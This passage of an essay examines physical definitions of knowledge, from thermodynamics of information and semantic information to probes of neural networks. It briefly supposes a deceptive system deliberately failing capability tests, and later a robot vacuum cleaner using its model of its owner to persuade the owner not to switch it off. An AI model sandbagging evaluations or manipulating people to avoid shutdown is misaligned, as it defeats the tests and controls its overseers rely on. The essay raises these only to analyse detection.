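Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that seem to perform tasks without a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accommodate them by allowing models to be trivial. An observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside the good set that the combined system never leaves once it is there. When the agent is in state x, we interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

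ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The theorem says that these beliefs change consistently with the agent's actions and observations, and always imply that its goal is met.

Suppose a greenhouse warms by 1 °C a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. The heater switches off when its sensor reads 21 °C and on when it reads 19 °C. Starting at 19 °C with the heater on, the system repeats four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If the good temperatures are 19 to 21 °C, these four can serve as R. We then say the heater believes the temperature is 19 or 20 °C when it is on, and 20 or 21 °C when it is off. When the heater is on at 19 °C and the sensor reads 20 °C a minute later, the heater stays on and its belief is still "19 or 20". That is less precise than the reading, but agents may forget under the theorem.

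A doorstop also qualifies. It has only one state, so we always attribute the same belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in, but they don't give a measure of how trivial a model is. They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, since the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the set R. A definition of knowledge based on the theorem would therefore be trivially satisfied. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

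### The theorems as definitions of knowledge

The theorems of Richens and his co-authors suggest a more demanding definition, on which an agent knows how its environment works to the extent that someone could recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. This definition can cover knowledge of the laws of physics, because the probabilities could be recovered even if they never varied. A student's mastery of laws that are the same in every run adds nothing to mutual information. The method for recovering the probabilities from goal-directed agents is also the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so it can't contain facts about a particular environment, as a trained probe can, or have chemistry built in.

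The definition can also allow for false beliefs. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, whether or not it is in the real world, Richens and colleagues' method recovers that model. Both papers say that such agents must have learned their models, but the proofs use only the agents' choices, so an agent assembled by chance would pass as easily as a trained one. The definition therefore suits Flint's purpose better than one that depends on the agent's history.

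But the recovered model need not be in any particular place. An enormous table could list the right action for every history and every goal. We could work out the door's probability of opening by comparing many entries, but no single entry would contain it. Richens and colleagues argue that a network's activations must encode a model, since the network's choices depend on them. This is true if "encode" means that the information can be recovered, but it doesn't show where the model is or that the network uses it to plan. They make no claim about how the agent uses the model, and decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

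The method also requires someone to give the agent goals and recognise its answers. A person testing Flint's shipping container doesn't know how to do either. A deceptive system could fail on purpose, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing. An agent may also have a good model but plan badly. Richens and colleagues accept that probing such an agent's activations might find knowledge that their method misses.

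The theorems also require competence across a wide range of goals, which is a serious restriction. A system that achieves a single goal very reliably may have great power over the future, but these theorems don't imply that it has a model of its environment. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, if none of a robot vacuum cleaner's tasks depends on its owner's psychology, its success at them is not evidence for or against its having a model of that psychology.

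Recovering a model from choices is therefore more useful as a sufficient condition for a kind of knowledge than as a definition. The mechanics textbook and the sunken map make no choices, so a definition based on choices would imply that they contain no knowledge, while a sufficient condition allows that they might.

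## The energy value of information

Information about a gas particle's location can be worth a definite amount of energy. That amount doesn't depend on anyone's goals, so it might provide the measure of useful information that a physical definition of knowledge needs.

The idea began with James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny intelligent being at a hole between two boxes of gas at the same temperature. The being, which William Thomson later named Maxwell's demon, lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One box warms up, the other cools down, and a heat engine could run on the difference. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that no machine running in a cycle can do work just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature.

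### Szilard's engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one particle and one bit. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, set out his engine in steps like these:

1. A box in contact with surroundings at temperature T contains a single gas particle.
2. Someone slides a partition into the middle of the box. The particle is equally likely to be on either side.
3. A detector finds out which side the particle is on and stores the answer, which is one bit.
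4. The partition now acts as a piston. If the particle is on the left, the machine lets it push the piston slowly to the right and lift a weight. If it is on the right, the piston moves left. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy that the particle loses.
5. When the piston reaches the end of the box, someone takes it out, and the box is as it was at the start.

A single particle in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its volume doubles from V/2 to V, it does work

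W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A faster piston would yield less. According to *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of memory* (2017), Szilard also pointed out that the engine needs a memory, because the answer must remain available until the piston has finished moving.

Now suppose the detector is wrong one time in ten, like the camera that watches the coin. The piston can no longer go all the way, because after a wrong reading it would have to squeeze the particle into no space at all. Sagawa and Ueda's formula implies that it should stop when the side that supposedly holds the particle fills 90 per cent of the box. A correct reading then yields kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 kT, and a wrong one costs 1.61 kT, so the average gain is 0.37 kT. The mutual information between reading and particle is 0.53 bits, which is 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit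 that natural logarithms give, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

If someone crosses the detector's wires so that it always reports the wrong side, the mutual information rises to one bit, but this engine loses 1.61 kT every cycle. The loss provides a physical sense in which a reading can be false, which mutual information could not provide. This sense depends on the engine, however, since an engine built for reversed readings would gain energy from them.

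### What the bound assumes

Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, had already proved a general limit on the work that a system in contact with surroundings at one temperature can yield:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Here I is the mutual information that the measurement provides, in nats, and ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, which is the work it could deliver at constant temperature without any measurement. Szilard's box returns to its initial state, so ΔF is zero and only the information term remains.

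The proof describes the controller only by what it measures and what it does to the system after each result, not by what it is made of or how much energy it uses. The system must start and finish in equilibrium, and the full amount is available only if the controller uses all the information it has measured. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) identifies further assumptions, such as a perfectly reversible feedback operation, and derives limits that hold without them.

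Real controllers can carry out only some operations. If Szilard's partition can only be vertical, one bit of information about whether the particle is in the top or bottom half of the box yields no work. In *Work, entropy production, and thermodynamics of information under protocol constraints*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2020) therefore divide the information from a measurement into parts that are accessible and inaccessible under the controller's constraints.

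Noise makes the value of information harder to determine. In *When trajectory-based bounds fail*, Ruiz-Pino, Bellon and Prados (2026) compared three limits on the energy that feedback engines can extract, each based on a different measure of information. None was always the tightest, and the limits that depend on detailed histories deteriorated quickly as measurements became noisier.

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built what they describe in *Information heat engine* as the first engine of Szilard's type. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres wide, to a glass surface in water, where random collisions made the pair rotate. An electric field gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, so it normally drifted downwards. Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer checked its angle. If the pair had moved up near a peak, the computer swapped the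 peaks and valleys 1.1 milliseconds later, so that the pair tended to settle further up the staircase.

The pair was in the right region in 5.9 per cent of checks, so each check provided 0.22 nats of information on average. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the switching put in, or 28 per cent of what the bound allows. The engine fell short of the bound partly because the switch was abrupt and partly because the computer did not use the beads' position in the other 94 per cent of checks. With a long enough delay before switching, the beads went down the staircase.

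### Erasing the demon's memory

The beads do not break the second law, because the camera and computer use energy too. But physicists disagreed for decades about which step in an ideal demon's operation must dissipate energy. Szilard thought it was measurement, and Léon Brillouin supported this with a specific model of a measuring device.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer found that erasing information normally releases heat. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2 in physical units. Resetting the cell to 0 reduces its entropy to zero, so by the second law the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which normally means that the cell releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum equals the work that Szilard's engine gains from one bit.

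Charles Bennett, who also devised logical depth, used this to explain why the demon fails. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), he argues that measurement need not use up any work. Copying an unknown bit into a blank cell is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy makes the cell blank again. But once the particle has spread through the whole box, there is no original left to subtract. The demon has to erase its record before it can start another cycle, and erasing it uses up the work the demon gained.

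John Earman and John Norton objected that a demon could avoid erasure by running one program for "left" and another for "right". The second program would end by changing a cell from "right" back to "left", which is reversible because the cell is known to hold "right". Bennett replied that both programs return to the same first instruction, after which the demon's state no longer shows which one it ran. Merging the two paths takes as much energy as erasure. He found more merit in another of their objections, that Landauer's principle depends on the second law and so cannot be an independent reason to believe that law.

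The work also need not all go into erasure. Sagawa and Ueda showed that in a memory whose states have different free energies, either measurement or erasure can be made to require as little work as one likes, but the two together require at least kT times the mutual information. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) supports Szilard's view, as its title indicates. For a definition of knowledge, the total work matters more than how it is divided between measurement and erasure.

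In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) fully describe an erasure experiment first reported in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead 2 micrometres wide in water. A laser switched rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells that could trap the bead. The left well represented 0 and the right represented 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, pushed the bead left by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They followed the same procedure whichever well the bead started in.

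They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's path. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave an average of 0.72 kT, close to Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. The average excluded the few runs in which the push failed to leave the bead on the left. The limit applies only to averages, and some individual runs released less heat than that or absorbed heat.

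*Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reports erasures that used the least energy possible in a limited time. The energy used beyond Landauer's limit depends on how far the procedure has to shift the probabilities of the memory's physical states.

### The cost of useless memory

Holding on to information can also waste energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system in state sₜ that a changing signal xₜ drives. When the signal changes to xₜ₊₁, it does work on the system, because the energy of each state depends on the signal. The system then relaxes towards equilibrium with the new signal. On average, the work lost for good during the change of signal is

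W_diss = kT [I(sₜ; xₜ) − I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁)]

with the information in nats. The lost work is therefore proportional to what the system's state carries about the present signal minus what it carries about the next one. Still and colleagues call this difference nostalgia. The reason is much the same as in Szilard's engine. A match between system and signal is worth up to kT per nat, and a change in the signal destroys part of the match before anything has used it.

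Suppose a bead can sit in either of two wells, and the signal tilts them to the left or right. The bead has time to relax fully at every step, and is then in the lower well with probability 0.9. This requires an energy difference of kT ln 9, or 2.2 kT, between the wells. If the signal stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the bead matches the next signal with probability

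0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

It carries 0.53 bits of information about the present signal and 0.32 bits about the next. The difference is 0.21 bits, or 0.15 nats, so each step wastes 0.15 kT on average, including steps at which the signal stays the same. The table shows the results for other signals.

| Chance that the signal stays the same | Information about the present signal (bits) | Information about the next signal (bits) | Work lost as the signal changes (kT per step) | Total heat released (kT per step) |
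|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.58 |

In the third row, the bead's memory is useless for prediction, and all of it adds to the waste. Still and colleagues conclude that a system with any memory of its environment must be predictive to run as efficiently as possible. They also add nostalgia to Landauer's limit, so a device must release heat for both the information it erases and its total nostalgia.

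The penalty for nostalgia does not rank the vacuum cleaner that keeps only its owner's favourite room above the one that records every evening. Nostalgia concerns a signal that does work on the system, and the owner's choice of chair does no work on old entries in a memory chip. The recorder can therefore keep them indefinitely without this penalty. Erasing them must dissipate energy, and Landauer's limit for the recorder's 138 bits is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of one photon of green light.

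Good prediction also doesn't guarantee efficiency. In the last row of the table, the signal usually reverses, so the bead's position is as informative about the next signal as in the second row. But the bead is usually in the wrong well when the signal changes, and it releases nine times as much heat. Nostalgia is only a lower bound on the total waste. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) found that the bound is tight when a system relaxes quickly and the signal drives it strongly, but nostalgia may otherwise be a small part of the waste.

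*Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) found that the best predictor often dissipates energy, because it can use its memory of earlier signals. Such a system can carry more information about the future than about the present. Its nostalgia is then negative, and the lower bound doesn't constrain dissipation. Still and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, which excludes most machines that act on their surroundings. A system that ignores the signal has no nostalgia, so efficiency alone gives it no reason to learn.

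*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) addresses this last problem by including learning in the measure. It relates the information a system gains and keeps to the energy it uses, and suggests that maximising epiplexity per joule would favour predictive structure over noise. But epiplexity depends on the reader's computing power, so epiplexity per joule does too.

### Work value as a criterion

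The work that a region's contents can yield is too simple a measure of the region's knowledge of its environment. A phone battery that stores 50,000 joules can do as much work as 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits at room temperature, but it contains no knowledge.

A blank memory causes a subtler problem for defining knowledge as the total work available. A memory cell known to hold 0 can yield kT ln 2 of work as it becomes random, just as Szilard's particle can when we know which side it is on. If the demon uses the cell to record the particle's side, the cell is no longer blank and can't yield that work, but the record lets the demon extract kT ln 2 from the particle instead. The total work available is the same before and after the measurement, so under this definition the demon learns nothing from it.

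One way to exclude both is to count only the term kT I in Sagawa and Ueda's bound and ignore free energy. But at a fixed temperature this is just mutual information in units of energy, so it has the same counterexamples as mutual information. All bits count alike, whether they are about a particle in a box or the owner's psychology, and the textbook on mechanics again scores zero. A new oddity is that the same record would contain twice as much knowledge at 600 K as at 300 K.

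The marks that light leaves on a rock yield no work unless some device can read them and act on what they indicate. We could therefore value information by the work that a particular device can extract from it. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) explains that the device determines which quantities are relevant. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes the bits a memory stores, each of which requires kT ln 2 of energy, from the usable bits, the only ones that can yield work. By this measure, physics separates valuable information from worthless, and the device needs no beliefs or goals and can be as simple as a detector and a piston. But another device would separate them differently, so we still have to choose a decoder, although here the decoder is at least a definite physical object.

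Even with the device fixed, kT I is a poor guide to how much energy information is worth in ordinary life. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is nearly out of power and only one of eight rooms has a working socket. Knowing which room it is takes 3 bits. By the bound, those bits are worth at most 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but they may let the robot reach the socket before it stops working and gain 50,000 joules. The bound still holds, because that energy was already available as free energy and the information only led the robot to it.

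## Information that keeps itself or its bearer in existence

A robot vacuum cleaner that is low on power may stop working if it doesn't know where the socket is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this kind of dependence to define a system's semantic information as the part of its correlation with the environment that it needs to stay in existence. The scores and prizes in earlier criteria came from outside the system. Survival could replace them, because whether a system persists can be determined without considering what anyone wants from it.

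### Scrambling a forager's memory

The test compares two futures:

1. Choose a system, an environment and a time span τ, and specify how likely each pair of starting states (x, y) is.
2. Let both evolve for τ, then measure the system's viability V, a number for the degree to which it still exists.
3. Start again from an intervened distribution, p̂(x, y) = p(x) p(y). The system and the environment each have the same states as often as before, but their states no longer match.
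4. Let both evolve for τ under the same laws. The amount by which viability is lower than in step 2 is the value of the information.

In an example with invented numbers, a forager's food is equally likely to be under either of two trees, and the forager remembers which. It also remembers which of eight equally common mosses grows nearby, a fact unrelated to the food. Its memory carries 1 + 3 = 4 bits. It goes to the tree it remembers, and survives the winter with probability 0.9 if the food is there and 0.2 if not. If viability is the chance of survival, V is 0.9. After full scrambling, the forager picks the right tree half the time, so V falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The value of the information is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35.

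Kolchinsky and Wolpert find out which bits matter by scrambling only some of them. They merge states of the environment into groups, so that the memory still reflects which group the environment is in but not which state within that group.

| What the memory still reflects | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and moss | 4 | 0.9 |
| Tree only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Moss only | 3 | 0.55 |
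| Neither | 0 | 0.55 |

The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that preserves full viability, which here is 1 bit. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own model, an agent in the middle of a row of five places knows which of them contains food. This information amounts to 2.32 bits, but only 1.37 bits are semantic, because the agent can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving.

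Their main viability function is the negative of the entropy of the system's final state, rather than its chance of survival. A living body's atoms must stay in a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. Using entropy also lets them compare the benefit of information with the physical minimum required to acquire it. In the five-place model, the information lowers the final entropy by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the minimum set by Landauer's limit. But they acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee life. A forager that always froze into the same block of ice, with every atom in the same place, would have zero entropy and therefore the highest possible viability.

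### Simulated foragers

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it crosses a square field. The forager collects any food within one unit and senses food up to four units away. When it senses food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it has collected some. The researchers added errors to the direction of this turn and measured the forager's average lifetime in 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

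Small errors made almost no difference, but lifetimes fell sharply once the noise passed a threshold. This threshold depends only on the two distances. For this forager, it is an error of up to 14.5 degrees either way, or about 3.6 bits of information per turn. With larger errors, the forager sometimes misses the food. The threshold stayed the same at six speeds and with four search strategies.

Lifetimes also fell very slightly when noise was below that level, because the forager took less direct paths. If we take the definition literally, full viability therefore requires a perfect sense of direction, which carries infinitely many bits. To make the measure usable, we have to specify how much loss of viability is negligible.

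The result also depends on how plentiful food is. If the forager moves fast enough through a rich enough field, it is effectively immortal even when it turns at random. Its sensor then contributes nothing to its survival, so by this criterion it has no knowledge of where food is, however accurate the sensor is.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, objected that this forager always knows exactly where the nearest food is. They simulated a bacterium that can only count the nutrients in its own and neighbouring squares. It keeps going straight unless the count falls or reaches zero, in which case it moves at random. Without food it starves in 20 steps, and the source of the food keeps moving. They found that the amount of information the bacterium can use to survive depends strongly on its environment.

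### Rocks, hurricanes and fires

The microscopic marks that light leaves on a rock in a field have almost no value by this measure, as we would want. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled a year later as if we had left them alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that swapping hurricanes also makes little difference over an hour, provided that each hurricane still has warm sea and cool air around it. A bird that has hidden food in a forest does much worse after such a swap, because its memories no longer match its surroundings.

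These verdicts depend on which rocks and hurricanes we include. Suppose half the rocks are blocks of salt in a desert and half are granite in a rainy valley. A rock's composition then carries 1 bit of information about its climate. This information helps the rocks persist, because swapping them at random would put many of the salt blocks in the rain, where they would dissolve. Under such a definition, a candle flame also knows where its candle is, since it would go out anywhere else.

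Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure that deals with both cases. It uses transfer entropy,

I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ)

which is what the environment's present state tells us about the system's next state if we already know the system's present state. They call the part of it that matters for survival observed semantic information. The salt and the flame score zero because they acquire nothing new. A bacterium that senses food and swims towards it scores more.

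A grass fire also carries information that keeps it in existence. Suppose a fire starts between a dry strip and a wet one, and we don't know which side is dry. The fire spreads to the dry side, so its next position carries 1 bit about the grass. If we break this connection, so that the fire moves left or right at random, it goes out in half the runs. By this measure, the fire has acquired semantic information about where its fuel is. A fire that winds through a patchy field can make hundreds of such turns, which weakens the reply that a fire has only a little semantic information and an animal has a lot.

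### Choosing a time span and a boundary

The bird's memory has no value over one second, because the bird won't starve that quickly, or over a thousand years, because the bird will be dead whatever it remembers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest spans between about 100 milliseconds and 100 years for people, but whether a particular memory counts can still depend on the span chosen within that range.

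These choices don't always give a single answer. If a bird remembers two stores of food, has time to reach only one and would do equally well at either, scrambling one memory wouldn't harm the bird, but scrambling both would. One of the memories is therefore semantic, but nothing determines which.

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined by the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say instead that the scientist chooses the viability function, although Kolchinsky is an author of both papers. They defend using viability on the grounds that it makes sense for any physical system and that almost any goal requires survival. They also admit that the researcher usually chooses the time span, the starting distribution and the boundary between system and environment. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a more recent proposal based on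 interventions, also starts with an agent and an environment that an observer has specified.

They suggest making these choices objectively by searching for the boundary, time span and starting distribution that give the highest score. This would suit someone testing Flint's shipping container, who doesn't know where any agent is. But the search would also find the highest-scoring description of everything else. For the candle flame, it would choose a distribution in which the flame could be in several places but is always on its candle.

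Some applications have gone back to an outside standard instead of survival. *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* replaces existence with operations that matter to the observer, because today's synthetic cells are not alive. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses a treatment's effectiveness as the standard.

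### Accurate memories and useless knowledge

A hypothetical forager remembers which tree has food but always goes to the other one. It survives with probability 0.2, and scrambling its memory raises this to 0.55, so the information has a value of −0.35. The forager's memory is accurate and its mistake is in how it uses the memory, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as misrepresentation. They separately define a state's content as the probabilities of the environment's states given that state, after scrambling away everything that doesn't affect viability. Under this definition, the content of the forager's memory "left" is that the food is on the left, which is true.

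The definition also can't easily describe a false belief on a single occasion. If a memory that the food is on the left is wrong one time in ten, the definition gives its content as a 0.9 probability that the food is on the left, which is still correct as a statistic when the memory is wrong. The free energy principle has the same problem. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, which defends this approach, accepts that its sense of "semantic" differs from the usual one, in which information has propositional content or is a basis for knowledge.

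Knowledge that doesn't affect survival scores zero, however accurate it is. An amateur astronomer's knowledge of distant galaxies scores zero, as does the forager's knowledge of moss. A professional's knowledge might count if it earned them money for food, but then its score would depend on the job market.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, uses the Buddha's teachings as an example of meaningful information that had little to do with how long its bearer lived. He therefore drops viability, and his measure is instead the change that scrambling some information makes to the future of the whole system, divided by the number of bits scrambled. The teachings score high, but so do things that mean nothing. If shifting a puff of air would completely change the weather a month later, the position of the puff has great "causal leverage". The measure still requires someone to choose the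 time span and what to scramble.

### Genes as knowledge without a knower

Kolchinsky and Wolpert ask whether information preserves the system that holds it, while the physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto ask whether it preserves itself. Their account belongs to constructor theory, Deutsch's proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a chemical catalyst.

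In constructor theory, a physical system carries information only if it could have been in other states and each of those states can be copied. Deutsch stresses in Edge's *Constructor Theory* that the same information can pass through very different physical objects, so we can't identify it with any of them. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, defines knowledge as information that can act as a constructor and cause itself to remain instantiated in physical things.

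A bacterium can have a gene for a protein that helps copy its DNA. The cell uses the gene to build the protein, and the protein helps copy the gene into the next generation. Each DNA molecule eventually breaks down, but the sequence can last for millions of years. If we replaced the sequence with a random one, the cell would probably fail to reproduce and the new sequence would disappear with it. The gene's sequence is therefore part of the reason it still exists. Nobody has to read or believe it, and Marletto calls it knowledge "without a knowing subject".

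Her argument for the definition starts with accurate construction in general. A car factory wears out, so something must rebuild it, and the laws of physics contain no design for one. The design must therefore be in a recipe that the factory, or whatever maintains it, can copy piece by piece while correcting errors. Correcting errors requires a digital code, because if every value on a continuous scale were allowed, no copy could be recognised as wrong.

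The bearer need not survive on this account. Pacific salmon die soon after spawning, and genes that contribute to this shorten the fish's life. If the system is a single fish, information these genes carry about the right season to spawn may therefore count against the salmon on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test. The same genes pass Marletto's test if spawning this way leaves more copies of them.

Marletto points out that a photocopier and an original together act as a constructor for that original. A page of random letters in a photocopier therefore helps to produce copies of itself, and so seems to meet the definition. To exclude it, we have to emphasise the word "cause" in the definition. The photocopier would have copied any other page just as well, whereas most other sequences in the gene's place would have died out. The same distinction excludes DNA that has no effect on the cell, even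 though cells copy it as faithfully as they copy genes.

Crystals are a less clear case, since some copy a pattern of layers as they grow. Marletto classes them as crude replicators, which copy too inaccurately to need an explanation in terms of design. But every real constructor is imperfect, so the definition needs a standard of accuracy to exclude crystals. The definition also gives no measure of how much knowledge something has. The closest thing in her paper is a measure of apparent design, which counts the parts of a recipe that would no longer serve the overall task after almost any slight change.

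### Chain letters, viruses and lost truths

A chain letter tells its readers to send copies to ten friends or suffer bad luck. The threat is false, but it makes some people copy the letter, and a letter without the threat might soon disappear. The letter therefore contains knowledge by Marletto's definition.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each copy of the letter leads on average to 1.2 copies in the next round, and each copy of a leaflet explaining that the threat is false leads to 0.9. If both start with 100 copies, after 20 rounds there are about 3,800 letters and 12 leaflets, so the false message is the one that keeps itself in existence.

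A defender could say that the letter embodies knowledge of how to get people to copy letters, rather than knowledge of what it states, because its wording is well adapted to superstitious readers, much as a gene is adapted to a cell. This reasonably describes what the letter and a gene have in common. But the definition mentions neither truth nor what knowledge is about, so it gives no basis for saying that the letter's knowledge concerns readers and not luck.

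Computer viruses fit the definition better, since a virus is a program that makes computers copy it. But if a virus relies on a weakness in an operating system, and everyone installs an update that fixes the weakness, the virus can no longer spread, even though the program hasn't changed. We could say that it still contains knowledge because it *could* spread on an old computer. That would also include the map that sank with its ship, since sailors who found it would probably have copied it. But someone could build a computer that copied only one random string and deleted everything else, and then that string would qualify too. So the definition has to limit the surroundings in which information must be able to preserve itself.

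False beliefs may be less likely to survive where people test them. Engineers are likely to abandon a wrong formula for the strength of a bridge after a few collapses, while a correct one stays in the textbooks. Survival is then some evidence of truth, but only because of the testing. Correctness doesn't depend on survival, since a correct proof whose only copy burns was as correct as one that thousands of students learn.

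Experiments have not yet settled any of this. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) describe experiments on the theory's principles for information and thermodynamics, but they discuss tests of its account of life only in a section they call speculative. Such tests could show whether the theory is right about self-reproduction, but not that we should use "knowledge" to mean self-preserving information.

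### Doing without an interpreter

Both proposals explain why some information matters without an outside reader to interpret it. The forager's memory matters because of how the forager uses it, and the gene because of how the cell uses it. Survival also gives knowledge a direction, which mutual information lacks. Scrambling the match between a bacterium and its pond may kill the bacterium but hardly changes the pond.

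Neither definition depends on the past, unlike theories that derive content from biological function. If a duplicate of the bird formed by chance, with accurate memories of where the food was, it would have as much semantic information as the original. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intended this so that they could also cover systems that never evolved.

The drawback of both proposals is that they count information as knowledge only if it helps itself or its bearer survive. If the robot vacuum cleaner has an accurate model of its owner's psychology but the model has no effect on how long the machine lasts, the model contains no semantic information. It would contain some if the machine used it to persuade its owner not to switch the machine off. Flint would certainly want to detect a model used that way, but he would also want to detect one that the machine could use to harm its owner without prolonging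 its own existence.

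## Combined tests applied to neural networks

If a robot vacuum cleaner has a model of its owner's psychology, the model is somewhere in its neural network, whether or not it helps the machine survive. Researchers can read and change every number in the network, but they still need to know what to look for. A definition of knowledge based on mutual information attributes knowledge to rocks, and one based on influence on action attributes it to keys. Some philosophers therefore require several conditions at once, so that each can exclude counterexamples that satisfy the others.

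### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network uses this information to perform its task.
- The activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

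The last condition is there because a false record, such as a slip from the printer with crossed wires, can carry as much information as a true one. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms over their eyes who reaches left for an object on the right.

Researchers test for information by training a probe to read the property from the activations and checking it on new inputs. They test for use by removing the information and seeing which errors follow. Suppose that BERT, an early language model, correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If it relies on a record that the subject is singular, erasing that record should make the two forms about equally likely. A switch to "waved" would be the wrong kind of error, because "waved" fits both singular and plural subjects.

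If h stands for the activations and a(h) for the altered activations, Harding requires that

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that might resemble the way later layers read the property. H is the entropy of the probe's answer, so the change must leave all such probes less certain. It must also leave probes for other properties nearly unaffected, or the network might fail because the change has damaged its analysis of the whole sentence. Nobody can check every probe and every property, so in practice the evidence comes in degrees.

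The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. We alter the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

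This test could also show that someone has mistaken a cow for a horse on a dark night, since correcting the state would improve what the person does. But the test needs a task, which Harding simply specifies. If the task were only to avoid large animals, the correction would make no difference. The test also assumes that the system uses its information sensibly. A forager that always goes to the opposite tree from the one it remembers would do worse if its false memory were corrected.

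*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions on information and use similar to Harding's, but rejects Harding's condition on misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success and failure, and that a general account should not depend on a task.

### A network trained on Othello moves

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore normally requires keeping track of the colours.

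Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves, without the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. They also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have relied on memorising whole games.

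They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than their 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board. Their error on an untrained network was never below 25.4 per cent, so their accuracy on the trained network was partly due to its training.

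To test for use, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or wrongly included move as an error. The table also includes later experiments from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

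| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Recolour a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc by adding a fixed direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
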